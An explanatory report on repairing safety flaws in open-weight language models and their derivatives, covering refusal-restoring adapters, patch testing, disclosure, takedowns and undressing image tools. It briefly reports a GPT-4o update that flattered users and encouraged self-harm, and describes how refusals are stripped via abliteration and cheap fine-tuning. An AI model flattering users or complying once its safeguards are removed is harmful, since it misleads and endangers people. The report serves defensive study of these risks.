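W is one of the matrices that a layer uses to write its results into the hidden state, and ΔW is the change to that matrix. The term vᵀW is the part of W that writes along the safety direction v. Multiplying it by v gives a full-sized matrix again, and λ sets the strength of the change. For the smaller models λ is 0.2, so if a layer of the base model would have written 10 units along v, the patched layer writes 12. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. Because the change acts along a single direction, it is rank-one and can be stored as one column and one row of numbers, which keeps the file small.

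Finally, the operator loads the stored change on a derivative that shares the base model's architecture, without training anything or extracting the direction again. Standard adapter software can load or remove the file. Extraction takes one to two minutes on a single graphics card.

The same kind of edit can also weaken a model's refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to release their adapters in stages, after a misuse review.

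### How much safety the adapter restores

The main test covered 14 models from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have between one and two billion weights. Two were the aligned base models, and the other 12 were to be repaired. The researchers ran 15 public benchmarks totaling 12,538 prompts. They kept about 40% of each benchmark out of the extraction step to score the models on prompts they had not used to make the patch. They grouped the results into four scores out of 100, where higher is better: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

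| Average score | Llama: aligned base | Llama: unpatched | Llama: patched | Qwen: aligned base | Qwen: unpatched | Qwen: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
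| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

In the Llama group, Han and Takahashi calculate that fine-tuning lowered scores by 4.2 points on average and that the patch restored about 2.3. Safety fell by 4.9 points after fine-tuning and rose by 8.5 after the patch, so the patched models scored higher on safety than the original. General ability fell by 9.5 points, and the patch restored none of it.

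The figure of 4.2 points probably overstates the damage from fine-tuning. One of the eight unpatched Llama models is the raw version, which never had the developer's instruction and safety training to lose. It scored worst, 15.5 points below the aligned model. The other seven lost about 2.6 points on average.

The patch worked less well on the Qwen group. Those models had lost 7.7 points on average, and the patch restored 2.8. Their safety score had not fallen, and most of the damage was over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests. Their score for accepting such requests had dropped by 20 points, and the patch lowered it by another 1.9.

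Larger models gained little or nothing overall. The researchers tried the method on four derivatives of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and four of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. The average score rose by 0.6 points for the Llama models and fell by 0.4 for the Qwen models, where losses of 7.6 points in accepting harmless requests and 2.5 in general ability outweighed a gain of 5.6 in safety.

All these figures are rough. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. With a single judge, the change in the safety score sometimes switched from a gain to a loss. The researchers describe the sizes of the changes as directional, and they did not have people label a sample of answers as a check.

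Han and Takahashi also do not claim that the adapter withstands adaptive attackers, who adjust their prompts until one gets past it, or white-box attackers, who have the weights. They tested only fixed prompts from existing benchmarks. The adapter is therefore meant for organisations that serve a derivative to the public and want it to refuse more reliably, not for stopping someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

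### SafetyLock and RESTA

Two earlier methods also take a correction from a base model and apply it to many derivatives. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafetyLock, which finds the attention heads whose activity best separates safe answers from unsafe ones and shifts their activity towards the safe pattern whenever the model runs. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it uses 24 heads. Making the correction takes 2 to 10 minutes, and applying it takes less than a hundredth of a second. In the researchers' own tests on models they had fine-tuned on toxic material, SafetyLock reduced harmful answers from 60% to below 1%, while the response rate on ordinary requests fell from 99.4% to 98.1%.

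SafetyLock chooses attention heads in much the same way as the truthfulness method that Wang and Veitch examined. Their results suggest that SafetyLock could work even if safety isn't located in the heads it chooses.

RESTA, from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, works on the weights as a whole. The researchers subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained counterpart. The difference is a safety vector, and they add a fraction of it to the derivative:

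patched weights = derivative's weights + γ × safety vector

With γ set to 0.5, harmful answers from derivatives of Llama-2-7B fell from 18.6% to 5.1% where the fine-tuning had used small adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had changed all the weights. In the second case the vector has one number for every weight, so the patch file can be as large as the model.

Han and Takahashi ran both methods on their eight Llama models. The table shows how many points each patch added or removed.

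| Patch | Safety | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock did far worse in Han and Takahashi's test than in the original paper. They used much smaller models that members of the public had fine-tuned, whereas Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned their own. They also ran SafetyLock at one fixed strength, and a weaker setting might have caused fewer refusals. Because they compared their own method with two rivals on a single family of small models, the tie with RESTA matters more than the exact ranking. RESTA looks better for an operator worried about over-refusal, and the new adapter looks better for one who wants the largest safety gain or an easily removed file.

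### Over-refusal as a side effect

A patch that makes a model refuse more often will usually also catch some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did with routine coding work. The most extreme case in Han and Takahashi's tests was a more forceful version of their patch. It raised the Qwen group's cyber-misuse score by 26.8 points but cut the group's score for accepting harmless requests to 4.6 out of 100. The harmless requests in that test are chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would have seen fewer refusals, but a model in this state would still be close to useless for a security team.

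The choice of harmless prompts used to build the patch can make a large difference to its effects. For their main version, Han and Takahashi took many of these prompts from tests of over-refusal. Subtracting the average for those prompts may have pushed the patched models away from answering similar ones. On Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative, this patch lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 4.8 points. When they rebuilt it with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, the score rose by 1.2 points instead. A Qwen derivative improved in the same way, but its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

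### Testing a patch before release

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure whether a patch is too narrow or too broad. They started with 27,870 prompts from public jailbreak tests and ran the usable ones on eight open models. They then selected 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had actually given harmful help, because a prompt that the model already refuses can't show whether a patch works.

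For each case they generate 29 related prompts. Nineteen ask for the same harmful thing in other words, in another language or with spelling mistakes. Ten are harmless but resemble the original in structure or vocabulary. If the original asked how to break into a stranger's house, a harmless prompt with a similar structure might ask how to repair a window, and one with similar vocabulary might ask how common burglary is.

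The patch then gets two scores. The first is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the model now refuses, and the second is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it still answers. The first score is low if the patch only works on the original wording. Developers need to report both scores because a patch that makes the model refuse everything gets 100% on the first and zero on the second.

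Canesse and colleagues used this method on four patching techniques that adjust a model's internal activity as it runs. Some patches caused severe over-refusal on the harmless prompts but hardly changed the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU questions rarely look like dangerous requests, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

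Averages can also hide damage to ordinary tasks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies negative flips, which are questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the update breaks. Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the update fixes 70 errors but breaks 50 correct answers. The total rises to 720, but the negative flip rate is 50 out of 700, or about 7%.

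Real updates can break more than that. On one programming test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the model, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These were full version updates to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so a small safety patch may well break less.

No single warning sign predicted the flips across all tasks and models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky requests back to the old version. That may work for an ordinary update, but the old version still has the flaw that a safety patch fixes, so an operator would first have to make sure that none of those requests could trigger it.

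A developer can't reliably predict what a patch will break, so they have to test every version on the same fixed set of questions. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers, which are simpler than chatbots. It stores the test set with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can change it unnoticed between versions. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some new versions did better overall but failed more often on particular kinds of input.

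If a patch is meant for derivatives, the developer has to repeat these tests on the derivatives. The Safety Direction Adapter raised the average for the Llama group, but three of the eight models ended up with lower overall scores. Han and Takahashi could not reliably predict which models would benefit, either from the creators' published notes or from internal measurements taken beforehand. They recommend testing each model with and without the patch before any high-stakes release. They found about 2,700 derivatives of just four small base models on Hugging Face, so a developer could test only a sample, and most operators would have to test their own.

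## Whether a fix reaches the copies and derivatives of open weights

A developer can publish a patched model the day it finishes testing. Getting the patch to the people who need it is harder, because nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the old weights, and many people run a version someone else has altered. The person who finds a flaw faces a similar problem earlier, when deciding whom to tell.

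### Who receives the report

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets an open-weight model to write working attack code, and the prompt also works on several derivatives. The developer could train a patch, hosts could filter the prompt, the makers of the derivatives could update them, and the model registry could post a warning. The researcher has to find a contact for each party, and some parties don't have one.

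*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI flaws. The policies that did so favoured flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. A report of a misuse flaw is therefore less likely to be considered than a report of a security flaw. The sample also consists of companies, whereas many derivatives come from individuals who have no disclosure policy.

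Even a good report often goes no further than the first organisation that receives it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. They found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the main developers had reporting channels.

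Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace these submissions. It has six required questions and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder chooses the recipients, and if the report names a model, the system adds its developer and the relevant coordinating bodies. The system doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a collection of unpatched flaws. But Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. A report about a base model would reach its developer, but not automatically anyone who had built on the model.

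*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres could let organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". The maker of a Llama derivative could presumably subscribe to the same tag, but this would work better for a company with a security team than for a student who uploaded a fine-tuned model two years ago and forgot about it.

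Public advisories for models cover even less than the reporting channels. The largest source is probably Insights DB, a database from the security company Protect AI, connected to Hugging Face. It lists files that can run malicious code when opened, hidden changes to a model's structure that produce chosen outputs, and unsafe operations that run during inference. It wouldn't list a model for giving harmful or false answers, such as instructions for attacking a water plant or an invented drug dose. The warnings also stay on the registry's website. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found no equivalent of the audit commands that alert programmers to vulnerable packages, so a program can load a flagged model without warning.

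### Publishing a flaw that some copies will always have

PHP's maintainers tried to keep their flaw secret until a fix was ready, and Solana's kept theirs secret until validators with about 70% of the stake had installed one. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable point to wait for, because it can't count the copies, and patching most of them doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old file. An embargo can give the main hosts and registries time to prepare, but some copies will still have the flaw when it ends, and some will never be patched.

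The flaw might stay secret a little longer than a software flaw would, because comparing the old and new weights shows an attacker only that many numbers changed. But the attacker can send both versions the same few thousand dangerous requests and note which ones only the old version answers.

The case for publishing a security flaw is good. A firm can't protect itself from a tampered model if it doesn't know about the tampering, and a developer that doesn't know who its users are can only reach them through a public notice. The emails that researchers sent after Heartbleed show that a warning can speed up patching. Publication also alerts people who have built the model into their own systems and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, inherited its flaws. Keeping quiet may achieve little, since anyone can study the weights and find the same problem.

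Publishing a misuse flaw is riskier because a full description also serves as instructions for exploiting it, which will work on the old weights for as long as someone keeps them. The people at risk can't install the patch themselves. Closed models may also be at risk, because attackers can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. Bengio and colleagues say these weaknesses are harder to find by working on the closed model alone.

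A reasonable compromise for misuse flaws is to publish the affected versions and the severity, but send the working prompt only to developers and hosts who can test a fix with it. Bitcoin's developers did something similar when they announced the crash and kept the counterfeiting flaw to themselves for two days. This puts small makers of derivatives at a disadvantage, because they are unlikely to be on anyone's list of trusted recipients and can't check their own models for the flaw without the prompt.

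### From the corrected release to the copies

Suppose the developer uploads corrected weights to Hugging Face under the model's existing name. A program that downloads the model by name will get the new file at its next download. But Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, which means specifying the exact revision to download, so that nobody can swap in a malicious file unnoticed. A program pinned to the flawed revision will keep downloading it until someone edits the pin. If a machine has no internet connection, someone has to carry the new file to it.

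Users may also struggle to tell which version replaces which. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) tried to match successive versions of language models and found that 57% of major releases and 65% of minor ones were missing from their owners' repositories.

Many people download a compressed copy of a model instead of the developer's file. The copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that GGUF, a format for such copies, makes up a large share of downloads. When the developer releases a fix, whoever made the compressed copy has to make another from the corrected weights and persuade its users to switch.

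A fine-tuned derivative also has its own complete set of weights, so changing the parent does not affect it. Its maker can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model if they still have the data and the budget. Otherwise they can try an adapter made for the base model, though Han and Takahashi found mixed results with this approach.

Merges are more awkward. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, and most methods do this by taking something close to a weighted average. For two parents:

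merged weights ≈ α₁W₁ + α₂W₂, where α₁ + α₂ = 1

Suppose a merged model has weights α₁W₁ + α₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the parents' weights and α₁ and α₂ are their shares. If the first developer's patch changes W₁ by ΔW, repeating the merge with the patched parent changes the result by only α₁ΔW. If that parent's share is 30%, the merged model gets 30% of the correction. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the flaw could disappear, persist or become harder to trigger. The maker has to test the merged model to find out.

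Finally, software that uses the flawed model has to switch to the corrected one. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) examined open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face. Projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, about 14%. Changes to ordinary software libraries were three times as frequent. Projects tended to add models and keep the old ones, most often because the developers wanted a new function. Programmers who have a routine for updating libraries may therefore have none for replacing models, and a project that adopts the corrected model may still use the flawed one elsewhere in its code. These were well-maintained projects with regular releases, so neglected ones probably do worse.

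### Finding the derivatives

To warn the makers of derivatives, a developer has to know which models derive from its own. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a base-model tag, but the tag is optional and nobody verifies it. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable tags on only 25.8%. Popular models were tagged more often, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads had no tag. If the derivatives of a flawed model had tags at the overall rate, a developer who found 100 of them through tags would miss nearly 300 others.

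Some parent tags are wrong because uploaders copy them from other repositories or edit them carelessly. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discarded parent tags that didn't match any model in its collection, including some that pointed to a folder on a computer. For merges with several listed parents, it kept only the most downloaded parent to count each merge once. That is sensible for statistics, but a developer who used the same rule to send out warnings would miss every merge in which the flaw came from a less downloaded parent.

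One can also identify a model's parent from its weights, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads small samples from fixed positions in a model's file and compares them with samples from the same positions in 37 known base models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where that parent was among the 37, with no false matches.

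The tool could still match a compressed model to its parent. On a scale where identical weights score 1, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. A developer could use such estimates to see roughly how much of a merge came from a flawed parent.

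At about two minutes per scan, checking the nearly three million repositories on Hugging Face would take one machine about 11 years, or 100 machines about six weeks. A registry could do that and then notify the owners of every model that appears to descend from a flawed one.

Such a search would still miss some derivatives. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, may pick up the same bad behaviour without sharing any weights. People can also deliberately disguise a model's weights. A more important limit for patches is that the tool can't always distinguish between versions of a model. Some fine-tuned models match two versions of Mistral-7B so closely that the tool can't identify which one they came from, and a patched model may differ from its predecessor even less than those two versions differ from each other. The scan could then show that a derivative belongs to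 the affected family, but not whether it comes from the flawed version or the corrected one.

### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published the most detailed evidence so far of what people do with models after a public warning. They looked for 16,977 Hugging Face models, all flagged by Insights DB by January 2026, in public code, base-model tags and applications.

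| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from 111 repositories that refer to flagged models |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 419 models fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged models |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 1,239 applications that refer to 657 of the flagged models |

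The figures count references, and a program that refers to a model may never load it. The most referenced model is a tiny one that programmers use in automated tests. More than three-quarters of the flagged models didn't appear in public code. But the researchers couldn't see private code or find derivatives that lack a parent tag, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Part of this exposure is real. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, and found 533 places where the code could trigger the flaw by loading a model flagged for unsafe file contents. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard to switch on. In the other 261, the programmer had turned the safeguard off or never turned it on.

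The study follows one model in detail, a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and it appears in 449 code repositories and 82 applications. Insights DB flagged it because its weights are in a pickle file. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run any code hidden inside it. In 2022, Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, which holds only the weights and a short description of them, so there is no code to run.

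Other people had fine-tuned this classifier into 24 derivatives, which together had almost 12,000 downloads. Only four had moved from the older format to safetensors. Scanners had not checked most of the derivatives, so someone who downloaded one would often have seen no warning, even though the parent had one.

One model's descendants are a small sample, and the study doesn't establish why the four changed format. Their makers may have reacted to the warning or just used newer software that saves files in the safer format.

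A larger study of the same switch had a similar result. Hugging Face built a tool that converts a model to safetensors and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or decline. Anyone can run the tool on any public model. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected 43,596 of these requests and found that most owners had ignored them, even though the patch was ready and only needed their approval. Part of the reason is probably that many owners had stopped maintaining their models, and a stranger's offer to replace a model file can look suspicious. Developers also reported errors when loading converted models, and sometimes worse performance.

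### Why a refusal update is a harder sell

The flaws these two studies describe are mainly in the files, so the holder has a good reason to fix them. Converting a file also isn't meant to change the model's answers. A refusal update does change the answers, and it mostly protects people other than the holder. Ordinary holders are therefore unlikely to install refusal updates more eagerly than they replaced unsafe files.

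The studies don't show how many would do so. Nguyen and colleagues collected data at a single point in time, so their figures don't show how quickly anyone reacted, and they didn't ask programmers whether they had seen the warnings. Some updates that add refusals might even spread faster than file conversions. If a developer includes the new refusals in a more capable model, people will download it for the capability and get the refusals as well. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects mostly change models to gain new functions, which suggests that combining the two would work better than a separate safety release.

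A fix wouldn't stop someone who wants the harmful help, because they can keep the old weights or remove the refusals from the new ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing.

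This makes the overall adoption rate a poor guide to safety. Imagine 10,000 copies of a model, of which 100 belong to people who want to misuse it and never install the patch (r = 1 in the earlier model). The other holders behave like the software users in the earlier example, where a fifth never update (r = 0.2) and the rest take 30 days on average. After 90 days, about 7,500 copies have the patch, but the 100 copies it was meant for are still unpatched.

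Patching the 7,500 copies still has some value. Many of them may run applications used by people other than their operators, and someone who types a jailbreak into a school's homework assistant gets whatever version the school has installed. The patch may also protect the owners of AI agents from instructions hidden in web pages.

### Hosts that can update for everyone

Many people use a model through a commercial host instead of downloading it, and the host can replace the model for all its customers at once. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off abusive customers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. A host that serves the model has them over its own customers, even though it had no part in the training.

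Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Each host that serves gpt-oss-120b can still switch its customers to another version, so a developer with a patch could protect many users by persuading a few companies.

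Hosts have reasons to update models slowly, because their customers have built products around the old version's answers and an update can break tasks that used to work. A host may therefore offer both versions for a while, and some customers will stay on the old one until the host withdraws it. But while customers switch, the host can put both versions behind a filter that customers can't turn off.

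How much this helps depends on what share of a model's use goes through hosts, and there seems to be no reliable figure for that. Casper and colleagues explain that the use of open-weight models is hard to track because it is so spread out. Download counts don't measure this share, because a host can download a model once and use it to answer millions of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues' counts give limited evidence of how far a fix would reach. The 1,239 applications with flagged models all run on Hugging Face's own service, so one company could warn the applications' makers or block the models. The 5,040 code repositories have many separate owners, and each would have to act.

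Hosts probably handle a larger share of the use of very large models than of small ones, because few people can afford to run very large models themselves. If a careful host cuts off someone misusing such a model, that person has to find a less careful host or pay for the machines to run it. If the model is small enough for a laptop, they can download it in an evening and run it themselves, so the host's update makes little difference.

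### Repairs without the developer

Open weights also have an advantage over closed models when something needs fixing. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can repair their own copy, whether or not the developer agrees, has time or still exists. Han and Takahashi built their adapters at a Japanese research institute, not at the companies that trained Llama and Qwen. Hugging Face converted thousands of unsafe files that belonged to other people. If the maker of a derivative has vanished, a user could try to carry over the base developer's correction with simple arithmetic:

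repaired derivative = derivative + (corrected base − old base)

A user could apply the fix to a derivative by adding the difference between the corrected and original models to the derivative's weights. RESTA similarly adds the difference between two models to a third. The user would have to test the result, because the derivative's own fine-tuning may interfere with the correction.

Customers of a closed model can't patch it themselves. If the operator decides that an error in a minority language isn't worth fixing, the error remains, and if the operator goes out of business, customers may lose the model. A hospital with a competent technical team could be safer running its own copy of an open-weight model, at least against security flaws and errors in ordinary use. Misuse flaws are different, because a person who knows how to add refusals to a model usually knows how to remove them too.

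Many holders of open weights don't have a competent technical team. A small clinic that chose an open model because it was free may have nobody who can repair it or judge whether a repair has worked. It can download a version that someone else has repaired, but it has to trust that the uploader fixed the flaw and didn't add another. Each repaired version is a new derivative, often without a tag identifying its parent model, that the next person who finds a flaw will have to track down.

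## What removing a model from public download achieves

A registry can stop offering a flawed model without waiting for a patch or the uploader's consent. If the uploader has vanished or deliberately removed the model's refusals, a takedown may be the only remedy available to people who don't have a copy. Hugging Face is the dominant registry for open-weight models and hosted more than 2.9 million of them in July 2026, so its decisions affect more people than any other registry's.

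### How a takedown works

A takedown begins when a scan or a person finds a problem. Hugging Face routinely scans for malicious code hidden in a model's files, but the scans can miss it. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models with malicious code that the scanners didn't flag. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format, and one scanner apparently failed to recognise them as pickle files. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a fake model, supposedly from the genetic-testing company 23andMe, whose hidden code searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. People had downloaded it thousands of times before a security researcher spotted it and Hugging Face deleted it.

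These scans don't test a model's answers, so the registry mostly learns of misuse flaws through complaints. Any user can report a model, and journalists do too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* says the news site sent the company a list of every page it had reviewed. A spokeswoman replied that the team is always working to identify content that breaks the guidelines, including content people report. Some complaints go to public authorities. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood took one to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the French media regulator in July 2026.

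Someone at the registry then has to compare the model with the content policy and decide whether to leave it up, restrict it or remove it. The usual restriction is a gate, which makes users accept conditions before they can download the files. On Hugging Face, a gate also gives the uploader the username and email address of each person who asks for access. A responsible developer could use that list to warn people about a flaw, which is impossible with an open download. But if the uploader deliberately removed the safeguards, that same person still controls who can download the model.

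Removal is more drastic, though its direct effects stop at the registry's own site.

| Where the model is | What happens when the registry removes it |
|---|---|
| The registry's download page | New users can't get the files there |
| Software that fetches the model when it starts | It fails, unless the machine has a saved copy |
| A copy somebody has already downloaded | It keeps working |
| A derivative on the same registry | It stays up until the registry removes it separately |
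| A copy on another site or a file-sharing network | It stays up |
| A demo running on the registry's own machines | The registry can switch it off for everyone |

After a takedown, visitors may find only a short notice. One disabled demo on Hugging Face now displays a statement that the content infringes the Content Policy, without naming the rule it broke. Such a notice is enough for a tool nobody should be using, but not for a medical model that sometimes invents doses, because the clinics already running it need to know what is wrong and where to find a corrected version. For a flaw of that kind, the registry would do better to remove the files but keep the page, with a warning and a link to the replacement.

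### The GLM-5.3 removal

Most of the difficult decisions concern models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. A common technique is abliteration, which grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more compliant. Free software now automates abliteration.

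In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is roughly one in 450 models on the site. The number of uncensored models is probably higher, since uploaders choose their own tags, but many of the 6,500 may be compressed copies of one another.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily forbidden, because someone may have removed them for another purpose. In early October the company took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. It was a version of GLM-5.3, the successor to the Z.ai model released the day after the Fable 5 shutdown. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated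 GLM-5.3 behind a gate and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders openly marketed models for attacks. The makers of one, a GLM-5.3 derivative, said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in their tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

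The policy therefore seems to depend partly on advertising, and the company doesn't apply even that test consistently. An uploader can also get around it by choosing a more innocuous name. The weights would be better evidence of what a model is designed for. Abliteration makes a model willing to use skills it already has, whereas further training on attack code may give it new ones. A registry could run the original and the derivative on the same hacking exercises and treat a clear improvement in the derivative as a sign that someone built it for attacks.

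Such a test would still pass a dangerous copy if the original model was already skilled. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding from September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Those figures suggest that an abliterated copy with no extra training could be useful to a criminal, even though it would show no improvement over the original.

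### Whether to host models without refusals

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls refusals censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine", and he doesn't think it makes the model a weapon. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Weidmann has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who download models with their refusals removed.

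Security teams do have a practical reason to want models that won't refuse. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's own site, reports that this didn't work and urges companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. Investigators have to feed a model large amounts of real attack material, which a commercial service's filters may well block. This is a reason to have an open model at hand, but a defender might manage with one that still has its refusals, or remove them privately without publishing the result.

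Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished product to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

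Arditi told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like something between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no limits, so that people could adapt a model to their needs without removing all its safeguards. That would suit a security team that needs help with malware but not with poisons. It would not affect the thousands of models already online with all their safeguards removed.

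Woodward's argument is more convincing, at least on what a registry should do. Researchers who study refusals can usually make the same edit themselves after a model is removed from Hugging Face. Removal most affects people who want the result but can't produce it, and there is little reason to think that most of them are defenders. This would change if abliteration became easy enough for anyone to do, because a takedown would then inconvenience almost nobody.

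### Tools that undress people in photographs

The effort a person has to make matters even more with image models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examines non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their agreement. It concentrates on Hugging Face Spaces, demos that people use in a web browser and that run on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so users don't have to download a model or own a powerful computer.

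On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to search the code of those that produce images or video for safeguards. Only 3% had any check on the output, and none screened the user's prompt or picture. Most of these checks used a free filter that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion, so the other developers could have added one with little effort. The researchers acknowledge that an automated review can misread code, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

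Next they tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request for a topless version. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing in the branding to suggest sexual use. The Spaces recorded each prompt and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

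| Finding | Share | Approximate number of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

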